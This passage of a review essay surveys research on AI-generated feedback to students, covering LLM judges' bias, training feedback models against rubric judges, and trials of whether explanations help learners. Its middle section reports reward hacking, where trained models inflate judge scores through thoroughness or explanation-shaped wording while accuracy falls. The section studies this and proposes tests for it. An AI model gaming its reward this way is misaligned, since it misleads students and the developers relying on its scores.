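In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a system in which separate models comment on different aspects of an essay and another model combines their comments. They tested it on practice essays for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study, and had OpenAI's o4-mini compare the system's feedback with the exam publisher's commentaries. When the system used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, its feedback won every comparison on both being "specific and actionable" and overall helpfulness.

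Two of the researchers then judged 12 pairs themselves, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed with an average kappa of 0.58, but the LLM judge's average kappa with the settled answers was only 0.14. The judge's kappa was zero on the two criteria that the system always won. Jordan and colleagues conclude that LLM judges prefer model-written feedback in a way that people do not.

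The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero by definition, even if people agree with it in eleven cases out of twelve. The system may also have deserved to be rated more actionable, because its prompt asked for advice to the student, while the commentaries were written to explain a score. Still, a developer can't use a judge that always gives the same answer to find out which comments to improve.

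*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger comparison, using feedback on short answers from a beginners' programming course at the University of Illinois. Students described in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on 90 answers, and OpenAI's o1 wrote 90. Three researchers rated all the comments without knowing who had written them, and o1 rated them too.

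The rubric has five criteria, each scored from 0 to 2 points. The agreement figures are kappas that penalise large disagreements more than small ones, and each range covers three pairs of raters.

| Criterion | What earns 2 points | Two people | A person and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Names something important that the student got right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Identification | States at least one critical error clearly | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
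| Guidance | Gives specific advice likely to improve the answer | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Concealment | Gives hints without revealing the answer | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Conversationality | Speaks to the student clearly and briefly | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Total score | | 0.55–0.58 | 0.31–0.41 |

The low agreement figures for conversationality are misleading, because people gave the same score more than 90% of the time. Nearly every comment earned 2 points, so there was little agreement beyond chance to measure. The low figures for identification matter more, since finding the error is much of the purpose of feedback.

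o1 was more consistent than the assistants in the researchers' ratings. They gave 8 or more out of 10 to 79% of o1's comments and 62% of the assistants' comments. o1 averaged 8.50, while the assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. Two assistants had higher averages than o1, and every assistant wrote a better comment than o1 at least once. The highest-rated assistant was a co-instructor of the course. The lowest-rated assistant typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution.

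That consistency is valuable for a student who can't choose her assistant. But a comment that misses the student's error entirely could still reach the threshold of 8 with points from the other four criteria, even though Chen and colleagues consider a comment unacceptable if it scores 0 on any criterion. The o1 comments date from late 2024, and newer models may do better.

As a judge, o1 rated its own comments higher than the researchers did and the assistants' comments lower. It also rated the co-instructor's comments roughly equal to another assistant's, although the researchers rated the co-instructor's far higher, at 9.63 compared with 7.03.

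### A different judge, or several

Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show whether o1 prefers its own writing or model-written text in general, because o1 judged its own comments. If models favour only their own writing, a developer can avoid this bias by using a judge from another company.

Żatuchin's re-analysis suggests that this would not be enough. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was and how much each judge liked model-written text, the models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6. But *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a November study, reports that judges scored text from their own model family higher, except for a Claude Sonnet model.

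Unlike those two studies, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined feedback. It found that Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges had only small preferences for feedback from their own model family. It measured how much more often a judge chose its family's feedback than the other judges chose that same feedback. This measure would not detect a tendency to overrate model-written feedback if all the judges shared it equally.

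The same study takes a majority vote among its judges, which helps when their errors differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that voting can't remove an error the judges share. In that work, LLM judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

Bias can also enter through the examples that define good feedback. For some of their training data, Chu and colleagues paired teachers' comments with GPT-5.1's rewrites and automatically labelled the rewrites as better. Jin and colleagues developed their checklist with 50 teachers' comments that a language model had rewritten and people had then corrected. On that checklist, the rewritten comments scored 0.97 out of 1 and the teachers' originals scored 0.69.

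### When the judge becomes the training target

Developers also use judges to train feedback models by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses to the same essay, the judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Jin and colleagues used this method in July 2026 to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write a comment and then a score. When both parts of the reward are active, the total is

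$$r = -\frac{|s - \hat{s}|}{0.1\,M} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j,$$

where $s$ is the human score, $\hat{s}$ the model's score and $M$ the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Each $c_j$ is 1 if the comment satisfies item $j$ of the checklist and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of items. On Nadia's scale from 1 to 5, $M$ is 4, so missing the right score by one point costs 2.5. A perfect comment earns 1.

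| Model | Checklist score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Trained on scores alone | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Trained on scores and the checklist | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt only | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Training on scores alone made the scores much better and the comments worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model at first used its comment to work out the score, then learned to predict the score directly, after which nothing kept the comment accurate. Consistent with this explanation, a version that never wrote comments scored essays just as well, with both versions reaching an agreement of 0.804. Even a comment written before the score may therefore contribute almost nothing to it.

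The checklist covers much of what a non-expert needs from a comment. Its "faithfulness" items concern grounding, and others cover whether the comment explains its judgement. The judge's instructions require the comment to connect a quotation to the verdict, not just place them side by side, and give the pattern "The essay states X, which demonstrates Y because Z."

A model can learn that pattern without learning to explain. Here is an invented comment that follows it:

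> You write "They are wrong", which shows that your argument is weak because strong arguments use longer sentences.

The comment's quotation is accurate, its conclusion is fair, and the word "because" connects them, but the quotation is a bad reason for the conclusion. A careful judge would reject the comment, but training rewards any comment that the judge it uses accepts, whether or not that judge is careful.

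*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger with a simple sum. The judge's score $J$ is the true quality $r_{\text{true}}$ plus a bias $B$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose one comment has a quality of 6 and no bias in its favour, while another has a quality of 5 but the judge adds 2 points because it sounds thorough. The judge then scores the second comment higher, 7 to 6. This is a single mistake in a one-off evaluation, but training on the judge's scores makes later comments more like the second. The points gained by sounding thorough can then grow while quality stays the same or falls, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

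Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then had three stronger models compare its answers from before and after training. The stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% concerned errors or things to avoid.

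The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases, from several training runs, in which the training judge had wrongly counted an item as satisfied. In about one in six, the answer made the required claim but left out the reason or qualification that was also required. Feedback training that depends on reasons is vulnerable to this mistake.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the process with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 only measured progress. Both judges' scores for Qwen3-8B's medical answers rose at first. After 240 training steps, Claude's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Removing a random half of the rubric's items at each step, so that no single trick always earned a reward, reduced that fall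 to 16.4 points.

### Testing for substance

Jin and colleagues took one such precaution by using DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the rewards during training and GPT-5.5 for the final evaluation. But the two models used the same checklist, so a comment that exploited a gap in it could score well with both. The researchers also compared the judge with an expert, who agreed with it on 40 of 43 pairs of comments, but they report no human ratings of the trained model's comments.

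Editing the essay would be a better test of whether the model has learned to explain. Suppose the model comments that "They are wrong" in Nadia's paragraph leaves the objection unanswered because no reason follows. A tester makes two copies of the paragraph, extending that sentence with "because the school could open its library at eight" in one and "because they are not right" in the other. A model that has learned to explain should drop the criticism for the first copy and keep it for the second, where "because" introduces no reason. A model that has learned only the form of an explanation may treat the copies alike, or support the old conclusion with a new quotation.

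Teachers who have never seen the checklist could also judge whether each reason the model gives is correct, before and after the model is trained. If the checklist score rises but the share of correct reasons does not, the model has learned to satisfy the checklist.

The judge needs a similar test. Jin and colleagues replaced each comment with one written about another essay, so the quotations revealed the swap, and the score on the evidence items fell to 0.11. A harder test would keep the quotation and the conclusion and replace only the words after "because".

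## Does explained feedback help people improve their work?

A comment can pass all the tests described so far without improving Nadia's next paragraph. To find out whether feedback helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they do with it. A fair number of studies now do this, but most compare feedback with no feedback, and hardly any compare the same feedback with and without its explanation.

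### What "useful" can mean

Researchers call feedback useful on the basis of very different measurements. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. *Liking.* Nadia rates the comment as helpful, or reports that she trusts it.
2. *Understanding.* She can say what is missing after "They are wrong" and why it matters.
3. *Acting on it.* She changes those sentences.
4. *A better revision.* A marker who doesn't know which draft came first gives the new one a higher score.
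5. *Better later work without help.* Her next essay, on another topic and without comments, answers an objection.

A student can reach a later level without reaching the earlier ones. For example, Nadia could raise her score by copying a clause, or learn a lot from a comment that annoyed her.

Whether people like the feedback is the easiest outcome to measure. Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, showed American physics students GPT-4o's comments on arguments they had written a week or two earlier. Most rated the comments "mostly useful" and "mostly accurate". Ratings were much the same whether or not students had answered the underlying physics question correctly. The students did not revise their arguments, so their ratings are the only evidence that the comments helped.

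People can also give higher ratings to the less effective feedback. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Santos and colleagues in which people preferred GPT-4o's ordinary explanations of programming errors, but fixed the errors faster with explanations from a model that had received further training.

Researchers seldom measure directly whether people understand feedback. Mihaylova and colleagues describe one study that did, in which programming students thought aloud as they read. Students who expressed an understanding of part of the feedback tended to improve their code afterward. In *Feedback from Generative AI*, Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025) studied whether students act on feedback, using data from 655 school classes on students' engagement in revision.

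### Feedback and the next draft

*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) is an early randomised trial that measured several levels at once. In it, 459 upper secondary students learning English as a foreign language wrote an argumentative essay in English. One group revised the essay with comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The other received only a general instruction to revise. A program trained on experts' ratings scored the revisions.

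The researchers report the differences as *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individual results:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{feedback}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}.$$

If essay scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a $d$ of 0.19 means the feedback group scored about a fifth of a point higher. The last column of the table converts each $d$ into the percentage of the comparison group that the average student with feedback would beat, assuming bell-shaped results. A value of 50% means no effect. The figures for usefulness and the new essay come from Chen and colleagues' summary of the trial.

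| Outcome | $d$ | Share of comparison group beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the revised essay | 0.19 | 58% |
| Quality of a new essay on another topic | 0.13 | 55% |
| Positive emotions | 0.34 | 63% |
| Motivation | 0.36 | 64% |
| Rated usefulness | 1.19 | 88% |

The effect on usefulness ratings was about six times as large as the effect on the revision. The comparison group was rating a bare instruction to revise, which gave them almost nothing to use, so the difference doesn't mean students overestimated the comments sixfold. But a developer who had only the ratings would expect far better essays than the students wrote.

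The result for the new essay was not statistically significant. Its p-value of 0.259 implies a plausible range for $d$ of roughly −0.1 to 0.35, so there may have been no lasting benefit, or one as large as the benefit to the revision.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, found a larger effect against a more demanding comparison. In a trial with 354 American undergraduates, teaching assistants wrote feedback either alone or with AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Students who received the AI-assisted feedback produced better revisions ($d$ = 0.50). The assistants may have filtered out poor suggestions, so the result does not show what students would gain from the AI comments alone.

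### When the feedback stops

Researchers can easily test students' later work in programming courses because a platform can switch the comments off. In *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 257 first-semester students at a European university into two groups. Both groups worked on optional exercises in 14 modules and saw the standard error messages from the compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run.

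In the first half of each module, one group also received comments with explanations from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model was prompted to explain what the error message meant, suggest how to fix the mistake and state the programming-language rule behind it. In the second half, that group received only the standard messages. The table shows the estimated difference between the groups, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant.

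| Measure | Comments on | Comments off |
|---|---|---|
| Final score on a task, from 0 to 1 | +0.029* | +0.016 |
| Share of tasks solved | +0.028 | +0.016 |
| Share of tasks with at least seven attempts and no solution | −0.025* | +0.019 |
| Share of tasks that took unusually long | −0.098* | +0.013 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefits disappeared once the comments stopped. The evidence for this is good on the two measures of getting stuck, where the advantage became a slight disadvantage, but weaker on scores. The estimated benefit for scores fell by 0.013, which is less than the standard error of either estimate, so a small lasting benefit remains possible. The only significant difference after the comments stopped was that the group that had received them was less often slow on difficult tasks. With 16 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

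The students also had few chances to learn from the comments, because these covered only compiler errors. Such errors occurred in under 10% of submissions in earlier work.

A similar trial of 248 students by Pankiewicz and Baker, which Chen and colleagues summarise, had a slightly better outcome. Of the students who received GPT-4o's comments, 81% rated them very or extremely useful. On a later test without the comments, the group that had received them finished in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the others, but scored no higher.

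In Kinder and colleagues' trial, 269 trainee teachers in Germany wrote a judgement about a school case. One group received GPT-4's comments on their own answers. The other received an expert's text, the same for everyone, which gave the correct decision and several ways to justify it. On a new case, the group that received GPT-4's comments justified their decisions slightly better but made no more correct decisions. They also wrote much longer answers, and the effect on length was ten times the effect on the quality of the justifications. Both groups received explanations, so the trial tested whether comments on a person's own work are better than a general text.

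### Students who choose to read it

Outside experiments, people can ignore feedback, and those who read it may already be more diligent or more in need of help, which makes the feedback's effect hard to isolate. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, a study of 885 college students training as tutors. In seven online lessons, the tutors wrote what they would say to a pupil in a given situation, and some could request feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo. For instance, when one tutor wrote, "I see you made a mistake in the first step," the model advised against mentioning the mistake directly and suggested a gentler wording. Each lesson ended with a similar situation and no feedback, so the study measured the tutors' later work, but only minutes after the feedback.

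Tutors who received comments scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on this final task than everyone else. But in a lesson on reacting to pupils' errors, the results depended heavily on the comparison group.

| Tutors in the lesson | Number | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Received the model's comment | 188 | 64.2% |
| Could request it but went without | 386 | 56.5% |
| Never had the option | 94 | 73.4% |

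Tutors who received the comment did about eight points better than those who went without it, but about nine points worse than those who never had the option. Neither difference isolates the comment's effect, because tutors decided for themselves whether to request it. In some lessons, the researchers had also offered it to everyone for a period, which made the groups less comparable.

Thomas and colleagues tried to correct for this. They used behaviour such as time spent, number of attempts and length of answers to estimate how likely each tutor was to request comments, then adjusted for that likelihood when comparing the groups. After the correction, two of the seven lessons showed significant gains, of 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations. The correction can't account for motives that didn't affect the recorded behaviour. Some of that behaviour might also result from the feedback, since a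 tutor who reads a comment may try again.

Mihaylova and colleagues studied an online web development course that used o3-mini in autumn 2025, GPT-5-mini from January to May 2026 and GPT-5.5 in June. The models' comments were often associated with better immediate results. With o3-mini, for example, a diagnostic comment was associated with about 50% higher odds that the next submission would be correct. But there was no clear difference in whether students eventually solved the exercise.

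The researchers then looked at project work that students did without comments during the GPT-5-mini period. Students who had received comments earlier in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of the project steps, and the others solved 98.1%. This isn't good evidence that the comments did harm, because students had to opt in and comments appeared only after a wrong submission, so students who struggled were more likely to get them. Even on project steps they began before their first comment, students who later received comments typically needed more attempts than those who never did.

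Karjus and colleagues' Estonian study followed 283 students through 13 weekly essays but had no comparison group. Each week, the students got comments on their essay from a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, and wrote a sentence or two about whether the comments were useful. The students found the comments helpful in 57% of cases, partly helpful in 34% and unhelpful in 9%. The share of responses that mainly described usable advice fell from 67% for the first essay to 43% for the last. The students may have become better judges of feedback or grown tired of the task.

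Finding a comment helpful did not predict a more reflective essay the following week. But a link would have been hard to detect, because 94% of the essays were at the same descriptive level and the grading did not specifically reward deeper reflection. Many students may also not have written the later essays themselves. An AI-text detector classed 8.5% of the first essays and 40.3% of the last as likely machine-written. The detector does not officially support Estonian, although it made no errors on 50 test texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. If the estimate is roughly right, the later essays are a poor measure of what the students had learned.

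### Separating the explanation from the rest

In all these studies, any explanation students received came with a verdict or advice. When their work improved, the advice alone might have been enough. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers have to vary only the explanation.

In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) came close to testing whether explained feedback helps people improve their work. Students received a grade from an automated system, either alone or with one of two explanations. One described in a full text how the system worked in general, and the other stated how accurate it was. Neither explanation changed the students' trust or motivation, but the grade had a large influence on these, especially how far it differed from the grade the student expected.

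Both explanations described the system, and neither connected the grade to a passage in the student's essay, so the result doesn't show whether an explanation that did so would help. It does suggest that if Nadia expects a 5 and gets a 3, a general account of the program may not change how she feels about it. The trial measured only attitudes, so it belongs at the level of liking.

*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2025) tested forms of explanation, including contrastive ones, from the social science that Miller surveyed. Its system explains predictions of whether a student will pass a course, rather than comments on a text. A neural network makes each prediction from 45 measures of online behaviour, such as how regularly the student studies. Standard explainable-AI methods estimate which measures mattered, and a language model turns their output into advice.

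The researchers showed 114 university students four explanations at a time and asked which they preferred. The students chose one from the new system 89.5% of the time. Three of the four always came from that system, so random choices would have given 75%, and the preference is real but weaker than it sounds. The students gave similar ratings to explanations based on different theories, so the ratings don't support contrastive explanations over the others.

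The participants also picked a next step, such as studying more regularly. Swamy and colleagues raised the corresponding measures in simulated students' data and reran the prediction. Average predicted performance rose by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explainable-AI method. This increase is evidence about the predictor, because no real student studied differently.

The best recent attempt to vary only the explanation concerns computer code. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject changes to a real project. A language model recommended a decision each time. Participants worked with three versions of the system:

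- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation with review comments
- the recommendation and comments, with further explanations beside highlighted passages of code

Trust was highest with the fullest explanation, at 3.99 out of 5, while agreement with the recommendation was highest with the middle version, at 89.2%. Both were lowest when people saw only the recommendation. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations might lead people to question the recommendations more often, but they did not test this directly. Agreement does not measure accuracy, because people can also agree with a wrong recommendation. The participants were judging other people's code and had no work of their own to improve.

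Bai and colleagues measured how much 48 people improved their work when they revised it. They compared their interactive rubric, which explains scores and suggests edits, with a read-only rubric and with ordinary written comments from a model. The interactive rubric led to the largest improvement, according to an LLM judge whose scores the team had checked against human experts. But the gain could have come from the suggested edits, the explanations or the layout.

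Studies of programming feedback also have difficulty isolating the effect of explanation. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) compares three forms of AI feedback with compiler messages alone. Students solved problems faster with AI feedback, and slightly faster still when it gave less guidance. In the later web development course, the platform chose largely at random between a guided hint about one problem and a broader diagnosis with less guidance. When comments were similar in length and reading difficulty, students made fewer further attempts after a diagnosis than after a hint in all three periods, but took longer to resubmit in the first two. The fuller explanation may have helped, but the two forms also differed in how many problems they covered and how much help they gave.

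*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) also randomised the kind of AI feedback, but it did not measure retention or performance on new problems. Mihaylova and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Marwan and colleagues gave beginners programming hints with explanations. The hints improved people's work on the tasks where they received help. A later benefit appeared only for skills they had already practised, and only in an unplanned analysis of people whom the researchers had asked to explain the hints themselves. This is weak evidence that writing an explanation may teach more than reading one.

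### The missing comparison

The table lists what the main studies measured and whether they isolated the explanation. "Revision" includes another attempt at the same programming task.

| Study | What differed between groups | Measures | Only the explanation differed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Comments or an instruction to revise | Liking, revision, later work | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Assistants' feedback with or without AI suggestions | Revision | No |
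| Zhou and colleagues | Comments added to error messages or not | Revision, later work | No |
| Thomas and colleagues | Comments available or not | Liking, later work | No |
| Mihaylova and colleagues | Comments or none, and two forms of comment | Revision, later work | No |
| Karjus and colleagues | No comparison group | Liking, later work | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Interactive rubric, plain rubric or text | Liking, revision | No |
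| Conijn and colleagues | Grade with or without an explanation of the system | Liking | Yes |
| Swamy and colleagues | Forms of explanation | Liking | Yes, but for a prediction |
| Gao and colleagues | Recommendation with more or less explanation | Liking, agreement | Yes, but for other people's work |

None of these ten studies gave people the same verdict and advice on their own work, with and without the reasons, and then measured whether the work improved. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) provides a precedent for such strict control by giving learners identical feedback and changing only whether they believe it came from a person or an AI.

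A trial of explanation could work in a similar way. Suppose a teacher has checked a comment on each student's paragraph. One group receives only the verdict and the advice:

> Your essay scores 3 for opposing views. After "They are wrong", add a reason that would answer these parents.

The second group receives the same two sentences with an explanation between them:

> Your essay scores 3 for opposing views. An essay at level 3 states an opposing view but doesn't give a reason against it, which level 4 requires. "They are wrong" shows that you disagree with the parents, but not why. You could add a reason after "They are wrong" that would answer these parents.

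The second comment is also longer, and length alone could make a difference. In the web development course, each additional 205 characters was associated with roughly half the odds of a correct next submission, though harder mistakes may simply need longer comments. A third group should therefore receive a comment that is as long as the second but only repeats the advice in other words.

The students would rate the comment, then show whether they understood it by choosing which of two new sentences would reach level 4. Teachers who didn't know which group each student was in would score the revisions. A few weeks later, the students would write about another topic without any feedback. The analysis should keep every student in their assigned group, even those who ignored the comment, because comparing only those who read it would bring back the selection problem.

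"Add a reason" tells Nadia what to do, so the first two groups might revise equally well. The later essay therefore matters most. If Sadler is right that students need to learn to compare their own work with a standard, the benefit of the explanation should appear when nobody tells her what to add. A trial that ended with the revision could miss that benefit.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

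$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

students. For the 0.19 that Meyer and colleagues found for revisions, that is about 435 per group. The explanation is only one part of the feedback, so its effect may well be smaller. Detecting a $d$ of 0.10 would take about 1,570 students per group, or around 800 if first-draft scores correlated at 0.7 with the final ones and the analysis took them into account. That is far more than any of the trials above, but a feedback tool already in use in hundreds of classes could reach enough students.

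The trial should use only correct comments. An explanation might also make a wrong comment more convincing, and testing that requires a different experiment.

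## Can people tell when the feedback is wrong?

Suppose the program gives Nadia's paragraph a 4 for opposing views and comments, "You answer the parents' objection firmly." This is wrong, because she rejects the objection without giving a reason. To notice the error, she has to know that rejecting an objection is different from answering it. She probably doesn't know this, or she would have given a reason in the first place, so she is likely to miss the error.

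Errors in a student's favour seem to be especially hard to notice, since a good mark gives the student no reason to look again. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which examines language models' feedback in statistics courses, cites a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that students have more difficulty detecting feedback that calls a wrong answer right. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers deliberately made an automatic grader err in both directions. Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect the grader. Marking right answers as wrong harmed only some students, and the others were probably more engaged with the material.

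How hard an error is to spot also depends on the kind of work being judged. In their statistics mock exam, Herklotz and colleagues classed some of GPT-4's errors, such as confusing euros and cents, as milder because they expected students to recognise them. Errors in feedback on code are harder to spot. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that students struggled to judge whether ChatGPT's feedback on programs was correct, unless both the feedback and the code were simple. Some students believed incorrect feedback. Others distrusted feedback because it was confusing or contained no code, though neither is strong evidence that feedback is wrong.

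### Why more trust proves nothing

Reliance on advice is usually called *appropriate* when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. A study that measures only trust, or only how often people accept comments, can't show whether their reliance is appropriate. Suppose students receive 100 comments, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong (invented figures).

| What students see | Right comments accepted | Wrong comments accepted | Total accepted | Sound decisions |
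|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 56 |
| Verdict with a persuasive explanation | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
| Verdict with a checkable explanation | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |

Both explanations raise acceptance from 60 to 80. With the persuasive one, students accept four comments in five whether the comments are right or wrong, so they are no better at telling them apart than before. They do make more sound decisions, but only because most of the comments happened to be right. A more informative measure is the gap between the two acceptance rates,

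$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}),$$

which is 0 for the persuasive explanation and $0.95 - 0.20 = 0.75$ for the checkable one.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on the outcome. Someone who follows the advice of the best doctor in the world and has bad luck has not relied on the doctor inappropriately. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would.

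Luck matters less in feedback, since a comment on a finished paragraph is right or wrong as soon as it appears. But the alternative definition describes Nadia's position well. If the program is usually right about opposing views and she is usually unsure, it is reasonable for her to follow it. She would need to know how accurate it is on essays like hers, though, and she would never catch an individual error this way. She would also get no practice in judging her own work, a skill Sadler thought students had to learn.

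### Empty reasons and convincing ones

People may respond to the form of a reason even when it has no content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known experiment by Langer and colleagues in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 93% if she added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, and 94% if she gave a real reason, that she was in a rush.

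Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people planned a diet for an imagined mother who dislikes salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Typical trust ratings were around 4 out of 5 with either kind of explanation and mostly 3 without any. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

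The groups were too small for statistical tests, all the participants had a background in computing, and the app contained no language model. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which could have persuaded people on its own. Still, an empty explanation is easy to write for feedback: "Your essay scores 3 because the program assessed your treatment of opposing views at level 3." A trial of explained feedback should include a version like this, as Eiband and colleagues recommend for explanations generally.

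Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people saw models' answers to questions with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident after reading expressions of doubt such as "I am not sure". Such wording would help a student if the program used it mainly when its comments were likely to be wrong.

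In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions and then saw a model's answers. Those who had been unsure became about 9 to 12 percentage points more accurate, but their confidence rose by far more. Those who had been confident hardly changed.

On difficult questions, people may agree with a model more often when it is wrong than when it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a model's answer without explanation or sources agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and they don't expect the pattern to hold generally. But students also tend to ask for help where their intuition is unreliable, so the selection is more realistic than it sounds.

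None of those three experiments concerned feedback. *Can LLMs Assist in Job Interview Preparation?* (Mahajani, Behzadan and Chaspari, 2025) came closer. In that study, 663 people rated comments that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, had written about whether answers in mock interviews explained too little or too much. A model's accuracy in classifying the answers had no clear effect on most of the ratings, including how informative or persuasive people found its comments. But the answers were other people's, and the raters might have read comments on their own answers more critically.

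People can also distrust correct feedback. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human reader. A student might similarly reject a correct score because the comment under it is clumsy.

### Flawed advice on students' own drafts

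The most direct evidence comes from a September 2026 experiment on students' own writing. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students in a data science course draft a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each draft. On the researchers' instructions, four were sound and four contained a flaw:

- an invented or misapplied theory, with references that don't exist
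- a data source irrelevant to the proposal
- a wrong interpretation of possible results
- a structure unsuitable for a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long background section

One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other also had to write a short reason for each decision. Both groups saw an on-screen warning that AI content can include mistakes.

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Gap |
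|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject (65 students) | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Accept or reject, with a written reason (64 students) | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Students who only had to click could barely tell good advice from bad, despite the warning. Writing reasons nearly tripled the gap between how often students accepted good and bad advice, without making them suspicious of all the advice. The share who accepted all eight suggestions also fell, from 31% to 16%, although that drop could be due to chance.

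The students' reasons show why they accepted flawed advice. Many reasons were only a short phrase, such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Others applied a rule of thumb, for example that more data always makes a study more credible, without asking whether these data were relevant to the proposal. Students often justified accepting the unsuitable structure by repeating the benefits claimed in the model's explanation, such as better flow.

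Students sometimes rejected a flawed suggestion without seeing the flaw. Those who rejected the wrong interpretation of results usually identified the error in its logic. When the flaw was an irrelevant data source or an unsuitable structure, many wrote only that the change was unnecessary, and some gave the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. Students who didn't accept everything typically took about five minutes when they wrote reasons and two when they didn't, so the extra time may account for part of the improvement.

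Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, so 65% is not an estimate of how often students accept errors from an ordinary tool. The exercise was also anonymous, and students might take more care over work that counts. The reasons that helped were the students' own, and nobody tested whether a better explanation from the model would have helped as much.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

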